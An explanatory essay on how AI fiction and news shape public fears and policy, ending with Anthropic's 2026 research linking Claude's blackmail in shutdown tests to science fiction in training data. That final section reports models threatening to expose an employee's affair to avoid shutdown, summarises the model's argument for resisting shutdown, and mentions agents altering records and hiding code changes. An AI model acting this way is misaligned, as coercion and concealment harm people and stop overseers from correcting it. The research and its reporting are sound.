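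Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter call the effect on these fans strong but don't report its size in the article.

The reminder was assigned at random, so it is reasonable to think that it influenced the fans. However, people weren't randomly assigned to be fans, and the result comes from a small part of a sample of 1,000, where flukes are more common. The most useful finding may be that the reminder showed no effect on everyone else. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

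### What happens when people read a warning

In one experiment, some people watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, and people with a clearer idea tended to feel closer to such robots and more willing to deal with them. The experiment tested attitudes to robots rather than fears of a takeover, but it suggests that films can make a strange technology feel familiar as well as frightening.

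Most of the newer experiments use articles, headlines or talks. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A factor of 1 would mean that the data favoured neither. These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

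The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the fear closest to the subject of these films. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, so the change in questions could explain part of any shift in the answers. They repeated the question about society word for word, which makes that result more trustworthy. But they compared these readers' answers only with their own answers from the start of the same session, and sessions took 38 minutes on average. After reading three alarming articles, these readers may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

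In the main part of the study, 718 other participants read neutral explanations of AI. Half the texts described the systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and half avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference. The phrase "killer robots" had also shown no effect. These results suggest that vocabulary matters less than critics of AI journalism tend to assume, at least after a single reading.

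An audience at Harvard University shifted a good deal further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a talk about AI and human extinction, followed by a discussion that covered both sides. The median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience was self-selected and its starting estimate was already very high, and the survey can't show whether the change lasted.

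Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the three largest experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

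The five existential headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 would result if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change their rating. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

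Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as some of its critics argue. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the first experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated AI's capacity for immediate harm slightly higher than the control group did. In the second, they rated the impact of such harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the correction. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

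The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both dangers. They are weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, because a reader can rate both dangers highly at once, while a committee that spends time on rogue superintelligence has less left for biased hiring software. They also provide little evidence about the effects of films. Headlines take a minute to read and are presented as fact, whereas a film lasts two hours, is presented as fiction, and may have been familiar to people since childhood.

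### Two presidents at the cinema

Films could matter without changing the average voter's mind if they reach someone in power. The best-known example is Ronald Reagan, who watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, on the weekend it opened. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into a military computer. The military has given the computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer nearly starts a world war because it can't tell a game from reality.

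A few days later, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984, after further study by officials, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in it.

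The account is credible, but the film wasn't the only cause. Fifteen months passed between the screening and the directive. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee made national news by breaking into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and Congress held hearings. Experts had also been warning about the problem since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the film's writers, so *WarGames* partly brought Reagan an expert's warning that earlier governments had mostly ignored. The film probably led to the question being asked sooner, and officials had to answer it because Reagan was the one asking.

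Reagan's directive addressed the film's warning about computer intruders but not its warning against giving a machine control of nuclear missiles. The second danger is the problem in *Colossus*, where it arises without a hacker.

The second story concerns *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), whose villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, tricks a Russian submarine into sinking itself early in the film. Joe Biden watched it at Camp David, and on 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. That day his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

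News reports sometimes simplified this to say that the film had prompted the order. Reed was more careful, and the dates count against the stronger claim. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May, and on 21 July the White House announced that it was already working on an executive order. Reed also said that Biden had seen faked pictures of himself and heard cloned voices, which are harder for a politician to dismiss than a film plot. The film may have made Biden keener, but his staff would almost certainly have written an order without it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

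### Fiction as training data

Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text, including novels and scripts about AI and decades of discussion of Skynet. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic suggested that training on such text had contributed to one of the most widely reported failures of the company's Claude models, a willingness to commit blackmail.

The behaviour appeared in a test in which researchers gave a model a goal and access to an invented organisation's email. In one version, the goal was to serve American interests. The model read that an employee named Kyle was about to shut it down, with his superiors' approval, and that he was having an affair. It could accept the decision or threaten to expose him. Models from several companies chose blackmail at least some of the time, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a version of the research for general readers, reports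 a rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, the models might have picked up bad habits from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no email account or other tools. When a model with such tools met a dilemma, it had little training to guide it and fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. They write that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

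Some of their evidence fits this explanation well. In a related test where the model can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. One would expect this if the model had learned how Claude behaves from safety training and how other AIs behave from fiction. Further safety training also reduced the bad behaviour, which counts against the first two explanations.

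The researchers then trained the model on about 12,000 AI-written stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains its reasons. None was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

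Training worked better when it included reasons for good behavior as well as examples of it. Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across three tests, including one for blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less text.

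These results support the company's explanation but don't prove it, because good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories didn't cause the problem. A more direct test would compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included stories of evil AI. The Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) therefore goes further than the research, in which science fiction is the best available guess about where the model got its expectations.

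At least part of the behaviour also has a simpler explanation. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model reasons that it has to serve American interests, that it can't do so once Kyle has shut it down, and that it must therefore stop him. This is the ordinary argument for resisting a shutdown. A model could reach it without having read about Skynet, or could have learned it from stories about Skynet or from the researchers who have spent years explaining it online, and the test can't show which of these happened.

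Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and don't know how well the methods will work on more capable ones or at other companies. They don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't know whether the stories need to show a psychologically healthy AI, as theirs did, or whether any stories about kind and ethical machines would work. Stories about kind machines would need to be chosen with some care, since the humanoids in *With Folded Hands* are unfailingly kind but still take away people's freedom.

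Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but the researchers warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tried. In later workplace simulations, Anthropic found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, which few villains in science fiction films do.
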